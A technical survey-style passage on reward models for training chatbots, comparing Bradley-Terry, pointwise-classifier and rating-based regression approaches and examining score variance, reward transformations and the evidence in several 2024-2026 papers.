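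Some reward models with high benchmark scores trained chatbots poorly. Results dropped significantly when the reward model was built from a different model than the chatbot, or had learned from a different kind of prompt. For example, reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct worked badly for training Tülu 3 8B, even though Instruct and Tülu both descend from Llama 3.1 8B and differ only in their later training. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the recipe of a top-scoring reward model to their own chatbot, rather than use the finished reward model.

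### Why the spread of scores matters

A reward model can rank every answer correctly and still train a chatbot poorly. An answer's advantage is the difference between its score and a baseline, so if all the likely answers have almost the same score, every advantage is close to zero and the chatbot barely changes.

Razin and colleagues measure the spread by the variance of the scores that a chatbot's own answers receive. In the seasons example, the variance is 0.61. They prove that the time the chatbot needs to improve by a given amount has a lower limit proportional to variance^(−1/3), so cutting the variance by a factor of a thousand raises that limit tenfold. The proof covers the slow, exact version of training and applies however accurate the reward model is.

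Their experiment used a chatbot with 2.8 billion parameters and treated an existing reward model as the true measure of quality. They trained five reward models on its labels, varying the share of comparisons that came from the chatbot's own answers rather than from an existing dataset. They also made a copy of the true measure that ranked answers in the same order but with smaller gaps between their scores. They then put all the scores on a common scale and trained the chatbot with each set.

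| Source of the scores | Variance | Accuracy on the chatbot's own answers | Accuracy on the dataset's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the chatbot's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on the dataset's answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True measure | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| True measure, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

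Training on the squeezed measure improved true quality much more slowly than training on less accurate reward models. For the first couple of passes through the data, a learned reward model even worked better than the true measure. After one pass, the gain in true quality had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and 0.94 with a combination of variance and accuracy. Its correlation with accuracy alone was negative, but that is weak evidence of a general pattern, because the comparison included a measure built to be accurate and slow.

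Accuracy mattered more as training went on. With the learned reward models, true quality levelled off sooner and could then fall, as in the work of Gao and colleagues. Razin and colleagues also tested a public reward model whose scores had the widest spread for every chatbot they tried. Because it was inaccurate, it produced the largest rise in its own score but not the largest rise in true quality. Best-of-n avoids the problem of spread, and a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for it.

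The spread of scores also depends on the chatbot. A reward model that clearly separates one chatbot's answers may give another's nearly equal scores, so the best reward model for training one chatbot isn't always the best for another. This may partly explain why a reward model's origin mattered so much in the RewardBench 2 experiments. Dividing by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO does, would enlarge the small gaps and the noise in them equally.

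### A recipe from 2026

Developers still train chatbots this way. Rufus-Air takes GLM-4.5-Air-Base, a public model with 106 billion parameters, through eight stages of training. Most of the reinforcement learning comes before RLHF and covers skills such as mathematics, coding and web search, where a program or a language model can check the result. RLHF comes last because Chang and colleagues consider its reward the easiest to exploit and wanted to train the chatbot against it as briefly as possible.

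Chang and colleagues took their scores from Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a public Bradley-Terry reward model, rather than collecting human labels of their own. They used these scores to train the chatbot with the GRPO algorithm. They describe such scores as "unbounded and noisy", and say that a higher score doesn't always mean a better answer. They also added a penalty for excessive length, because earlier stages had made the chatbot's answers longer without making them correspondingly more useful.

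The penalty applies only to answers with a positive score, but the comparisons used to train a Bradley-Terry model don't determine where zero is. When Chang and colleagues scored existing datasets with this reward model, the preferred answers averaged 17.1 in one dataset and −4.2 in the one whose prompts they eventually used. A long-winded answer to a prompt with generally low scores could therefore go unpenalized.

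Chang and colleagues tried several sets of prompts. HelpSteer3 had varied and complex instructions that the reward model couldn't score reliably. Training on it raised the scores only slowly, while the chatbot got worse at scientific reasoning and following instructions. Prompts with many detailed constraints failed for a similar reason. Results from Malik and colleagues are consistent with this. On RewardBench 2, the same reward model picked the right answer for 94% of the safety prompts but only 50% of those with precise instructions. Chang and colleagues settled on about 76,000 simpler prompts from an older Anthropic dataset and ignored the human preferences that came with them.

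The RLHF stage raised the chatbot's win rate against an older GPT-4 model from 83.1% to 89.1% on difficult prompts, and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing. The other abilities Chang and colleagues tracked during this stage changed by at most 1.3 points. The chatbot improved even though it and the reward model belong to different model families, the kind of mismatch that hurt results in the RewardBench 2 experiments. Chang and colleagues didn't try a reward model built on their own chatbot, which might have done better still. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged which answers won, and no human raters checked its judgments.

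## Is a correct order enough, so that an ordinary classifier will do?

To show a user the best of several answers, software only has to identify the best one. It doesn't need to estimate whether that answer would beat the runner-up 60% or 99% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model estimates these percentages, but *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) argues that the task doesn't require them. It proposes an ordinary classifier instead, the kind of program that sorts email into spam and not spam.

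### Order consistency

A reward model is order consistent if it puts any two answers in the same order as their true values. If r is an answer's true value and r̂ is the reward model's score for it, then for any two answers with different true values

(r̂₁ − r̂₂)(r₁ − r₂) > 0

The product is positive whenever the two differences have the same sign, whatever their sizes. If the true values of the seasons answers A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0, then scores of 10, 1 and 0 and scores of 2, 1.9 and 0 are both order consistent.

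Nobody can observe the true values, so Sun and colleagues measure how often the reward model's order matches the raters' labels. They assume that raters pick the better answer more often than not, and more reliably as the difference in value grows. The Bradley-Terry formula and Thurstone's model are both special cases of this assumption. If it holds, the more likely label on every pair is the correct one, so with unlimited data, the model that matches the most labels orders every pair correctly. "Correct" again means what most raters prefer, so an order-consistent model can still score the false answer B above the true answer C.

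Sun and colleagues also prove a weak guarantee for models that fall short of this ideal. It sets a minimum share of pairs that the model orders correctly, but even with the most favourable constants, this minimum is above zero only if the model contradicts fewer than one label in 16. A perfect model contradicts every mistaken label, so even for a perfect model the guarantee is useless once raters err more than about 6% of the time. A simpler argument gives a stronger guarantee. The model orders a pair correctly whenever the label is right and the model agrees with it, so if 10% of labels are wrong and the model contradicts 10% of labels, it orders at least 80% of pairs correctly.

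The Bradley-Terry model is meant to give calibrated probabilities as well as a correct order. A model is calibrated if the answers it gives a 73% chance of winning do win 73% of the time. Sun and colleagues suggest that calibration may be harder to learn than the order alone. They point to neural networks that classify well even though their probabilities are overconfident.

### Splitting the pairs

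Their method takes four steps.

1. Split each preference pair into two separate examples, each made up of the prompt and one answer.
2. Label the winner 1 and the loser 0.
3. Train any classifier to predict the label from a single example.
4. To score a new answer, take the predicted probability p that it would win and convert it into a logit, ln(p/(1 − p)).

Suppose 100 raters compare each pair of answers about the seasons, with 73 votes for A over B, 73 for B over C and 88 for A over C. A has won 161 of its 200 comparisons, B 100 and C 39. A classifier that learns these win rates scores A at ln(161/39) = 1.42, B at 0 and C at −1.42. Bradley-Terry scores, with B also set to 0, would be 1, 0 and −1. The order is the same, but the classifier's gaps are 42% wider.

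The Bradley-Terry model predicts a comparison from the difference between two scores, so swapping the answers automatically reverses the prediction. A pointwise classifier, which gets one answer at a time, has no such rule. It has to learn from the data that when one answer wins, the other loses. Sun and colleagues show why training on single answers can still control the order. If the classifier labels the winner as a winner and the loser as a loser, the winner has a positive score and the loser a negative one, so they are in the right order. A pair can therefore be out of order only if the classifier gets at least one of the two answers wrong:

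P(pair in the wrong order) ≤ P(winner misclassified) + P(loser misclassified)

This is a union bound, meaning that the chance of making at least one of two errors is at most the sum of their chances. (The printed version adds rates of agreement instead of error, which makes it true but useless, and the printed Bradley-Terry loss is missing its logarithm.) Even the corrected bound can be very loose. In the seasons example, the best possible classifier mislabels 178 of the 600 single answers, including half the appearances of B, because B wins as often as it loses. The bound then allows the classifier's scores to disagree with the labels on up to 59% of the pairs, but they disagree on only 22%.

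A similar relationship holds between the two training losses. For a winner with score w and a loser with score l,

Bradley-Terry loss = ln(1 + e^(l − w))

classifier loss = ln(1 + e^(−w)) + ln(1 + e^l) = ln(1 + e^(l − w) + e^(−w) + e^l)

The classifier's loss is always larger than the Bradley-Terry loss, so scores that make it small also make the Bradley-Terry loss small. Its two extra terms compare each answer's score with zero rather than with the other answer's score, which affects what the model learns. If the winner currently scores 3 and the loser 2, the Bradley-Terry loss pushes the winner's score up by 0.27 and the loser's down by the same amount. The classifier's loss pushes the winner's up by only 0.05 and the loser's down by 0.88. It treats the loser as a bad answer, although it may be a good answer that was compared with a better one.

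### The 12,000 runs

Sun and colleagues compared the methods in over 12,000 runs. Six chatbots wrote the answers: Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B, each with and without fine-tuning on answers by GPT-4. The prompts came from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness datasets, with about 42,000 training prompts in each. Public reward models replaced the human raters and supplied the gold scores for the final test.

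Gemma 2B converted each prompt and answer into an embedding, and three small reward models learned only from those fixed numbers. They were a three-layer neural network trained with the Bradley-Terry loss, the same network trained as a classifier, and LightGBM, a classifier built from decision trees. Sun and colleagues count the wider choice of software as an advantage of classifiers, since they consider a neural network the only practical option for their Bradley-Terry model. They probably overstate this restriction, because LightGBM can also learn from rankings.

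They added errors to the labels with the formula

P(correct label) = σ(β × gap in gold score)

where β is the reliability of the simulated raters (unrelated to the β that sets the KL penalty). Values from 0.5 to 10 produced error rates from 38% down to 5%. The number of labelled pairs ranged from 5,000 to 40,000. For the test, each chatbot wrote 500 answers to each of about 2,300 new prompts in each dataset, the reward model picked one, and the gold model scored the choice.

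At a reliability of 1, the classifiers generally picked answers with higher gold scores than the Bradley-Terry model did, whatever the number of labels. Their scores also fell less as the error rate rose. The Bradley-Terry model did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. Classifiers also generally did better on two other datasets, HelpSteer and UltraFeedback.

The results appear as charts of gold scores, with no table of effect sizes. A gain in gold score doesn't show how often a reader would prefer the answer the classifier picked. The error bars cover five repeats of each run with different random seeds.

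Human labels probably fall in the range where classifiers did better. If two raters agree 72.6% of the time, as InstructGPT's did, between 16% and 27% of labels differ from the majority view, depending on how the disagreement is spread across the pairs. A developer who keeps only the pairs on which several raters agree, as in HelpSteer2-Preference, might bring the error rate below 10%, which might favour Bradley-Terry again.

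The experiment added errors to the labels using the Bradley-Terry formula, with β only changing the scale. The data therefore matched the Bradley-Terry model's assumption exactly, so a failure of that assumption can't explain the classifiers' advantage. The difference must lie in how the two methods learn from a limited number of noisy labels, but Sun and colleagues don't identify the cause. The simulated raters also had no circular preferences or opposing camps, so the experiment gives no evidence that a classifier handles those better.

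Some of the difference may depend on training settings. Sun and colleagues used one configuration so that only the method varied, and they expect that tuning would improve the results. A Bradley-Terry network that overfits noisy labels could gain more from tuning than the classifier. *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (2025) adds a regularisation term to the Bradley-Terry loss, a penalty meant to help the model with unfamiliar prompts and answers. This raised accuracy on complex tasks by over 5%. Chatbots retrained with the regularised model wrote answers 40% shorter and gained 7% on AlpacaEval 2.0, an automated benchmark. Comparing the classifier with a regularised Bradley-Terry model would be fairer.

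### Comparing answers to different prompts

Raters normally compare two answers to the same prompt. Sun and colleagues see no theoretical need for this, because a reward model that works from embeddings can compare any two prompt-answer pairs. For example, a rater could judge whether answer A responds better to the seasons question than a limerick does to a request for one.

Sun and colleagues argue that raters can compare answers to different prompts more accurately. A chatbot's answers to the same prompt are often about equally good, so raters make many mistakes. If the average quality of answers also varies between prompts, answers to different prompts will usually differ more in quality. Sun and colleagues prove that comparing across prompts then makes labels more accurate on average. They assume that the quality of answers to each prompt follows a symmetric distribution with a single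 peak and the same shape for every prompt, and that each increase in the quality gap helps raters less than the one before.

For example, suppose the quality of answers to one prompt follows a bell curve with a variance of 1, and raters have a reliability of 1. Raters then label 72.5% of same-prompt pairs correctly. (The paper prints 67.5%, which corresponds to a variance of 0.5.) If the average quality for each prompt also follows a bell curve with a variance of 1, raters label 77.8% of pairs from different prompts correctly.

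Reward models trained on cross-prompt comparisons picked better answers in both datasets. To find out why, Sun and colleagues ranked ten answers to each prompt by gold score and built two artificial sets of same-prompt pairs. When they paired the two middle answers, the reward models often failed to improve on the chatbot, and cross-prompt comparisons helped a lot. The benefit shrank when they paired the best answer with the worst. Randomly chosen pairs had score gaps about as small as those of the middle pairs, which suggests that ordinary preference data may have the same problem.

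This is good evidence that the quality gap between compared answers matters, but weaker evidence for asking people to compare answers to different prompts. A gold reward model scores any answer, so it can always compare a limerick with an explanation of the seasons. But if its developers trained it on comparisons between answers to the same prompt, as is usual, their data did not determine how its scores for one prompt should compare with its scores for another. The simulated raters were therefore consistent, but on a scale that may have no meaning for people. Human raters might instead choose the answer to the more interesting or more important question.

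The theorem also concerns how many labels are correct, not how much they reveal about answers to a single prompt. If every answer about limericks were far better than every answer about the seasons, raters would label all the cross-prompt pairs correctly, but those labels would give no information about whether A is better than B. The advice also conflicts somewhat with the paper's convergence theorem, which supports comparing answers of fairly similar value because large gaps are hard to estimate. This conflict matters more for Bradley-Terry, because a classifier needs only the order.

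### Retraining uses the gaps

Sun and colleagues write that changing the scores without changing their order "won't affect optimization results". This is true of best-of-n but not of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. There, the best policy multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(score/β), where β is now the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model. The chatbot in the earlier example gave A, B and C with probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. At β = 1, retraining it on five sets of scores that all rank A first, B second and C third would give very different results.

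| Source of the scores | Scores of A, B, C | New probabilities of A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 2, 1, 0 | 0.53, 0.29, 0.18 |
| Pointwise classifier | 1.42, 0, −1.42 | 0.66, 0.24, 0.10 |
| A moved further ahead | 10, 1, 0 | 0.9997, 0.0002, 0.0001 |
| B moved closer to A | 2, 1.9, 0 | 0.37, 0.50, 0.13 |
| Log-sigmoid, with B as reference | −0.31, −0.69, −1.31 | 0.34, 0.35, 0.31 |

With scores of 2, 1.9 and 0, the ideal policy gives the false answer B half the time, even though the reward model ranks A above B. B was more common than A to begin with, and A's score is only 0.1 higher, which isn't enough to make A the more common answer.

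The gaps between scores also affect each step of training. In the earlier example of ten draws, B had an advantage of +0.3, so the first update made it more likely. If A's score is raised to 10, the average becomes 2.3 and B's advantage becomes −1.3, so the first update makes B less likely.

None of this proves that the Bradley-Terry gaps are the right ones. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, argue that they aren't, and derive the log-sigmoid scores in the last row of the table. They start from a different goal, a chatbot whose answers follow its original distribution, restricted to answers that are good. By Bayes' rule, the new probability of an answer should be proportional to its original probability times the chance that it is good. The KL formula produces this at β = 1 if the score is the logarithm of that chance.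 If "good" means that the answer would beat a chosen reference answer, the score should be

u = ln σ(r − r_ref)

where r is the answer's Bradley-Terry score and r_ref is the reference answer's.

The transformed score rises almost as fast as r while an answer is well below the reference, and flattens out above it. Suppose one answer would beat the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9%. Their raw scores differ by 2.3, so retraining at β = 1 multiplies the odds of the second answer against the first by ten. A reader would barely notice the difference between the two answers, and Wang and colleagues doubt that a learned reward model can detect it reliably. Retraining on the transformed scores multiplies the odds by only 1.01.

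They tested this by retraining a small version of Google's PaLM 2 with PPO on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, using many strengths of KL penalty. For harmlessness, the reference was the score of a stock refusal such as "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, it was a score that only about 15% of the chatbot's answers would exceed. The transformed scores gave higher win rates for a given KL divergence. Other language models judged the answers, so people might not agree. Still, the reward models were the same and each prompt's answers kept the same order, so the improvement came entirely from changing the gaps between scores.

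The gaps also matter when a developer adds two scores together. Suppose one answer has a 90% chance of counting as helpful and the same chance of counting as harmless, while another has chances of 45% and 99%. Their raw scores have the same total, so training wouldn't favour either. Adding the transformed scores is equivalent to multiplying the chances, which gives 0.81 for the first answer and 0.45 for the second, so training would favour the first. If the two judgements are independent, these products are the chances that each answer counts as both helpful and harmless.

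Wang and colleagues also consider classifiers trained on answers that people have labelled good or bad. For these, the score to use is the logarithm of the predicted probability, rather than the logit that Sun and colleagues use. If winning a comparison counts as being good, the seasons answers would have probabilities of 0.39, 0.37 and 0.24 after retraining, instead of the 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10 in the table. A classifier's probability can go straight into the formula, whereas applying a log-sigmoid to Bradley-Terry scores requires a reference answer, because their zero point is arbitrary for each prompt.

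GRPO normalises scores within each group, which removes some of these differences. In a group containing A, B and C once each, both the Bradley-Terry scores and the classifier's become +1, 0 and −1, because both sets are evenly spaced. But normalisation doesn't remove uneven spacing. Scores of 10, 1 and 0 become +1.15, −0.48 and −0.67, so training pushes B down, while 2, 1.9 and 0 become +0.62, +0.53 and −1.15, so training pushes B up.

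Razin and colleagues also prove an extreme case of how nearly equal scores slow training. For a simplified chatbot in which every answer has its own adjustable probability, they show that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that gets almost every pair wrong. This is a worst case that no developer would build on purpose, but training a classifier only for accuracy doesn't specifically reward well-spaced scores either.

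A developer who trusted only the order could replace the scores in each group with their ranks. All order-consistent reward models would then train the chatbot the same way. But this would discard the difference between a clear win and a near tie, which the raters' votes contain.

### When win rates mislead

A pointwise classifier scores an answer by how often similar answers win, which depends on their opponents. Suppose four answers have true scores of 4, 2, 0 and −2, and raters compare the first with the second and the third with the fourth, but never compare across the two pairs. The second answer is compared only with a better one and wins 12% of the time, while the third is compared only with a worse one and wins 88% of the time. The classifier therefore scores the second answer −2 and the third +2, which reverses their true order.

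The Bradley-Terry model gets the gap of 2 within each pair right, but it can't rank all four answers either, because no comparison links the pairs. Suppose raters also compare the second answer with the third, as often as they compare the other pairs, and 88% prefer the second. Bradley-Terry then recovers all four scores, up to a constant, but the classifier doesn't. The second answer wins 12% of its comparisons with the first and 88% of those with the third, an average of 50%. The third also wins 50% of its comparisons, so the classifier gives the two answers the same score, even though 88% of raters prefer the second.

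Shared features, such as accuracy and detail, can link the pairs instead. If the pairs share neither answers nor useful features, Bradley-Terry has no advantage over the classifier.

The classifier ranks answers correctly when they all face the same mix of opponents. A better answer then has a better chance against each opponent, so it wins more often overall. Sun and colleagues give a weaker argument. They prove that the classifier's logit is at least as high as the true score minus a constant, but a lower limit on each score doesn't determine the order. *ThoughtProbe* (2025), which uses classifiers to guide a language model's search through lines of reasoning, repeats their proof and states the assumption that opponents are drawn at random. If raters compare every pair equally often, Bradley-Terry also ranks answers by win rate (the Borda count), so the two methods give the same order.

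In the standard version of the experiments, each pair was two random answers to one prompt by the same chatbot, so every answer to a given prompt was compared against a similar range of answers. Many developers choose pairs differently. They may compare a strong chatbot's answer with a weak one's, or an answer with an edited version of itself. If they pair a mid-range chatbot with a stronger one on coding questions and a weaker one on poetry, a classifier could learn that the mid-range chatbot's code is bad and its poems are good, when both are average.

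Even with random pairs, competition varies between prompts. A mediocre answer to a question that the chatbot usually gets wrong will have a high win rate. This does no harm when the reward model ranks answers to that question, as long as the embedding lets it account for the prompt. Cross-prompt comparison would remove the problem, because every answer would face opponents from the whole dataset. This may be one reason it helped the classifiers, though it also helped the Bradley-Terry model.

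### From simulation to retrained chatbots

Sun and colleagues tested the reward models with best-of-n rather than using them to retrain chatbots, because PPO would have required a separate training run for each of the 12,000 set-ups, with settings that are difficult to get right. Best-of-n needs no tuning and can reuse the same 500 answers for every reward model. But a correct order is certainly enough for best-of-n, so the results support the classifier only in a case where the theory already does. They leave open how it would perform in reinforcement learning.

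The fixed embeddings are another difference from normal practice. *Reusing Embeddings* (2025) argues that they let reward-model research run with less computation, so that more people can reproduce it, and uses them to repeat some earlier work. This is a good reason to use embeddings in research, but it doesn't show that a classifier keeps its advantage when millions or billions of parameters can change during training.

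Later papers have used the result more than they have tested it. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), a survey, repeats the conclusion that classifiers can outperform Bradley-Terry models, particularly with noisy labels, but relies on the original study. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) gives some theoretical support for the wider idea of learning an order from single answers. It proves that reducing a reward model's squared error on individual scores also lowers an upper limit on how often the model misorders pairs. However, the proof covers models that predict numerical scores, not classifiers trained on wins and losses.

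A more decisive experiment would fit a classifier and a well-regularised Bradley-Terry model to the same human labels, retrain the same chatbot with each, and ask new raters to compare the two resulting chatbots' answers. It should also vary how the pairs of answers are chosen, since random pairs from a single chatbot are the easiest case for a classifier.

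## Do direct ratings work as well as comparisons?

A classifier trained on wins and losses still needs comparisons. A regression reward model doesn't. People give each answer a mark, and the model learns to predict that mark. The network is the same as before, but the loss is the squared error

L = (r̂ − s)²

where r̂ is the model's score for the answer and s is the rating it received.

### Learning to predict a mark

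Suppose a rater gives answer A, the full and correct explanation of the seasons, 6 out of 7, and the model predicts 4. Training raises the prediction until it reaches 6, then stops changing it. A Bradley-Terry model trained with one label per pair has no such stopping point. This may be why, in HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues could train on ratings for two passes through the data, while a Bradley-Terry model overfitted after one.

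If several people rate the same answer, the loss is smallest when the model predicts their average rating. Ratings of 6, 5 and 1 give a target of 4, so one strong objection lowers the target a lot, whereas in a comparison it would count as a single vote.

Ratings also give scores a fixed scale. The regression models in these experiments learned from ratings between 0 and 4, where 4 means perfectly helpful, and their predictions typically stayed in that range. A developer can therefore discard every answer that scores below 3, whatever the prompt. The best Bradley-Terry model from the same project gave scores between −33.5 and 2.7, and no cut-off makes sense on that scale, because an answer at −15 was as likely to be the better answer in its pair as the worse one.

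### What the scale gets wrong

Squared error removes the logistic curve but assumes that a 5 means the same thing whoever gives it. Suppose a strict rater would give A 5 and the false answer B 3, while a lenient rater would give them 7 and 6. Both prefer A. If the strict rater marks only A and the lenient one only B, the data contain a 5 for A and a 6 for B, and the model learns the wrong order. A comparison avoids this because one person judges both answers. Coarse scales also hide preferences between answers that get the same mark.

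Ratings could in principle capture the strong feelings that comparisons miss, such as those of the 20% of users in the earlier example who gain a lot from reading about Pell Grants, but only up to the top of the rating scale. Suppose everyone rates the answer that omits the grants 3 out of 4. Most users rate the answer that includes them 2, and the other 20% can rate it no higher than 4. Its average is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 4 = 2.4, so the regression model also scores the more valuable answer lower.

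### Comparisons with a strength attached

Comparisons can carry strength too, if raters say whether an answer is slightly better, better or much better. Call these strengths m = 1, 2 and 3, and let Δ be the score gap between the chosen and the rejected answer. Wang and colleagues tested two ways of using m. The first, which they credit to Llama 2, a family of models from Meta, puts a margin inside the logistic function:

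L = −ln σ(Δ − m)

The second is their own and multiplies the whole loss by the strength:

L = −m ln σ(Δ)

The margin sets a wider target gap between the two responses' scores when the preference is strong. The scaled loss counts a strong preference as if it occurred three times in the data. The table shows the effect on a pair whose winner the raters called "much better", where "push" means the size of the gradient that widens the gap.

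| Current gap | Plain loss (push) | With margin (push) | Scaled (push) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 3.05 (0.95) | 6.00 (1.00) | 9.15 (2.86) |
| 1 | 0.31 (0.27) | 2.13 (0.88) | 0.94 (0.81) |
| 3 | 0.05 (0.05) | 0.69 (0.50) | 0.15 (0.14) |

Wang and colleagues prefer the scaled loss, partly because the margin produces a high loss (2.13) on a pair that the model already orders correctly. They suggest that this could lead the model away from its correct predictions. This seems doubtful, because both losses still push to widen the gap on such a pair, and about equally hard. They differ more at the extremes, where the scaled loss pushes nearly three times as hard to correct a bad mistake and has little effect on a pair once the gap is 3.

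The scaled loss and the margin loss also treat strong minorities differently. Suppose 80 users call the answer without Pell Grants slightly better and 20 call the answer with Pell Grants much better. The plain loss puts the answer without Pell Grants ahead by ln(80/20) = 1.39. The scaled loss counts each "much better" vote three times, so the 20 votes count as 60 and the lead shrinks to 0.29. If each counted five times, the order would reverse. The margin loss instead increases the lead to about 2.1. It limits each vote's effect on the gap to a gradient of at most 1, so the minority's margin of 3 adds almost nothing, while the majority's margin of 1 still widens the gap. The drawback of the scaled loss is that σ(Δ) no longer estimates the chance of winning.

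### Ratings and comparisons of the same answers

Until 2024, nobody could test ratings against comparisons fairly, because public datasets had only one or the other. HelpSteer2-Preference has both for the same answers. Wang and colleagues used them to train reward models based on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, then tested the models on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2. RewardBench has 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, and the overall score is the average of a model's accuracies on chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning.

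| Reward model | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Regression on five attributes | 92.4 |
| Regression on helpfulness only | 93.0 |
| Bradley-Terry, plain | 91.5 |
| Bradley-Terry, margin | 91.5 |
| Bradley-Terry, scaled | 92.7 |
| Regression on helpfulness, then plain Bradley-Terry | 92.7 |
| Regression on helpfulness, then margin | 93.0 |
| Regression on helpfulness, then scaled | 93.7 |
| The 93.7 model, extrapolated | 94.1 |

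The best regression model and the best Bradley-Terry model trained from scratch score about the same, at 93.0 and 92.7. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format of the data matters little as long as training uses all the information in it, including the strength of each preference. The last step, extrapolation, moves the parameters further in the direction that led from the regression model to the Bradley-Terry one. The resulting model topped a public leaderboard of more than 140 reward models in October 2024.

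Small differences in the table mean little, because with about 3,000 test prompts each score has a standard error of around half a point. Wang and colleagues also used RewardBench scores to choose among several saved versions of each model, which inflates all the scores. When they removed 42 training prompts that partly overlapped with the benchmark and retrained the model that had scored 93.7, it scored 93.3.

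The evidence that ratings and comparisons complement each other is somewhat better. Starting from the regression model, which scored 93.0, the researchers trained one version on real comparisons and another on pairs derived from the ratings. Training on real comparisons raised the score to 93.7, while the derived pairs brought no improvement, at 92.9. The order of training also mattered. A Bradley-Terry model retrained on ratings reached only 92.2, probably because its initial scores, which ran from about −35 to 5, were so far from the 0-to-4 rating scale.

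But each rater in this dataset saw a prompt with two answers, rated both, and then said which was better. Rating the answers together lets a rater adjust one rating in light of the other, and it means the same people's standards apply to both. The difference between the two ratings had a correlation of 0.90 with the recorded preference. Ratings from people who each saw only one answer, which would save developers from having to collect pairs, might do worse.

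Wang and colleagues also did not retrain a chatbot with each of the matched reward models. Their closest test was to run PPO with an older regression model, trained on the same ratings but built on Llama 3. The chatbot's score on Arena Hard, where GPT-4 judges responses to 500 difficult user requests, fell from 55.7 to 49.3. With the reward model that scored 94.1, it rose to 58.6. The two reward models differ in too many ways for this result to count as evidence against ratings in general.

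### Forty smaller models

A year later, a larger study found that ratings worked much better than comparisons. In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) mainly wanted to know which language model to build a reward model on. They took 40 chat models with 0.5 to 10 billion parameters and trained two reward models from each, a regression model on the HelpSteer2 ratings and a Bradley-Terry model on the HelpSteer2-Preference comparisons. They tried ten learning rates for each reward model. Replacing the usual choice, Llama 3, with the best model of similar size raised RewardBench scores by 3% to 14%.

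The training method mattered more. Regression scored higher for 37 of the 40 models, and its average lead across all 40 was 13 points. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for instance, it scored 83.2 against 68.7.

The regression models had more data to learn from than the Bradley-Terry models. The Bradley-Terry models learned which answer in each pair raters preferred, but not how strongly. They also learned from fewer answers, because HelpSteer2-Preference leaves out pairs that raters couldn't rank, while the regression data kept the ratings of those answers. That left 6,766 training pairs with one binary label each, compared with roughly 20,000 answers with five ratings each. Ahrabian and colleagues then chose the weights for combining the five predicted ratings by checking them against held-out preferences, so the regression models also had some help from comparisons.

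None of this explains why the 70-billion-parameter models scored about the same. Wang and colleagues left out the same pairs, and their plain Bradley-Terry model, which also ignored preference strength, trailed regression by only 1.5 points. The obvious remaining difference is model size. Ahrabian and colleagues say the gap is much smaller for stronger models and may close at 70 billion parameters. In their own results, however, the gap averages about 5 points for models with fewer than 2 billion parameters and about 16 for those with 6 billion or more.

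A likelier explanation is that much of the Bradley-Terry training failed. Falcon3-7B-Instruct scored 50.6% on the chat category after Bradley-Terry training, about what guessing would give, and 96.6% after regression. Ahrabian and colleagues report far more overfitting and instability with Bradley-Terry than with regression. Their Bradley-Terry runs were also very short. One pass through 6,766 pairs in batches of 64 takes 106 updates, and the first 20 were a warm-up, whereas regression had around 600 updates. A 70-billion-parameter model may already represent answer quality well enough to need only a few updates. Wang and colleagues found that even their large model benefited from starting with regression, because a fresh Bradley-Terry model has a high loss at first.

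With more comparisons, the result can reverse. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* reports a RewardBench score of 64.2 for a small Gemma model trained on 40,000 comparisons and 55.8 for the same model trained on the HelpSteer2 ratings. But Ahrabian and colleagues got 64.6, apparently using the same model and ratings, so the details of regression training, such as how to weight the five attributes, can shift the result by nearly nine points. The 40-model study makes a good practical case for ratings with a small model and a few thousand comparisons, but it doesn't show that ratings are better in general.

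### Ties, and strengths that nobody recorded

Ahrabian and colleagues say that Bradley-Terry with binary preferences can't model answers that people find indistinguishable. The limitation lies in the labels more than in the formula, which predicts a 50% chance for two answers with equal scores. A developer could count each tie as half a win for each answer:

L = −½ ln σ(Δ) − ½ ln σ(−Δ)

This loss is smallest when the gap is zero. If the model scores B 2 points above C, the terse but true answer, training on a tie between them pushes the gap toward zero with a strength of 0.38. Dropping the tie leaves the false gap in place. HelpSteer2-Preference dropped the 22% of its samples that averaged out to zero, and neither study tried training on such pairs. Many were disagreements rather than true ties, though, and Wang and colleagues expected them to add noise.

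Raters' behaviour may reveal how strong a preference is when they haven't recorded it. People tend to choose faster when they have a strong preference, and *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses this to rank comparisons by strength. Some raters are slow in general, so the method ranks comparisons only within a group, such as those by one rater. It then applies the Plackett-Luce formula to the score gaps, with an extra item fixed at zero in last place. For example, a rater might pick A over B in two seconds and B over C in nine, so the first comparison ranks above the second. If both gaps are 1, the formula gives this ranking a probability of 0.31. If the gaps are 1.5 and 0.5, the probability is 0.39, so training favours a wider gap for the quick decision. With only one comparison in a group, the loss is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss.

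In simulations, the method needed 61% to 83% as much data as Bradley-Terry to reach the same performance. The response times were also simulated, using assumed links between speed and preference strength. Kaufmann and colleagues also report gains with language models, using agreement between raters as the signal. But speed and agreement both measure how easy a choice was, not how much it matters.

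Fang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *ChARM*, take the margin from the language model instead. Their reward model judges chatbots that play fictional characters, and it can still generate text. The margin is

m = (loss on the rejected answer) − (loss on the chosen answer)

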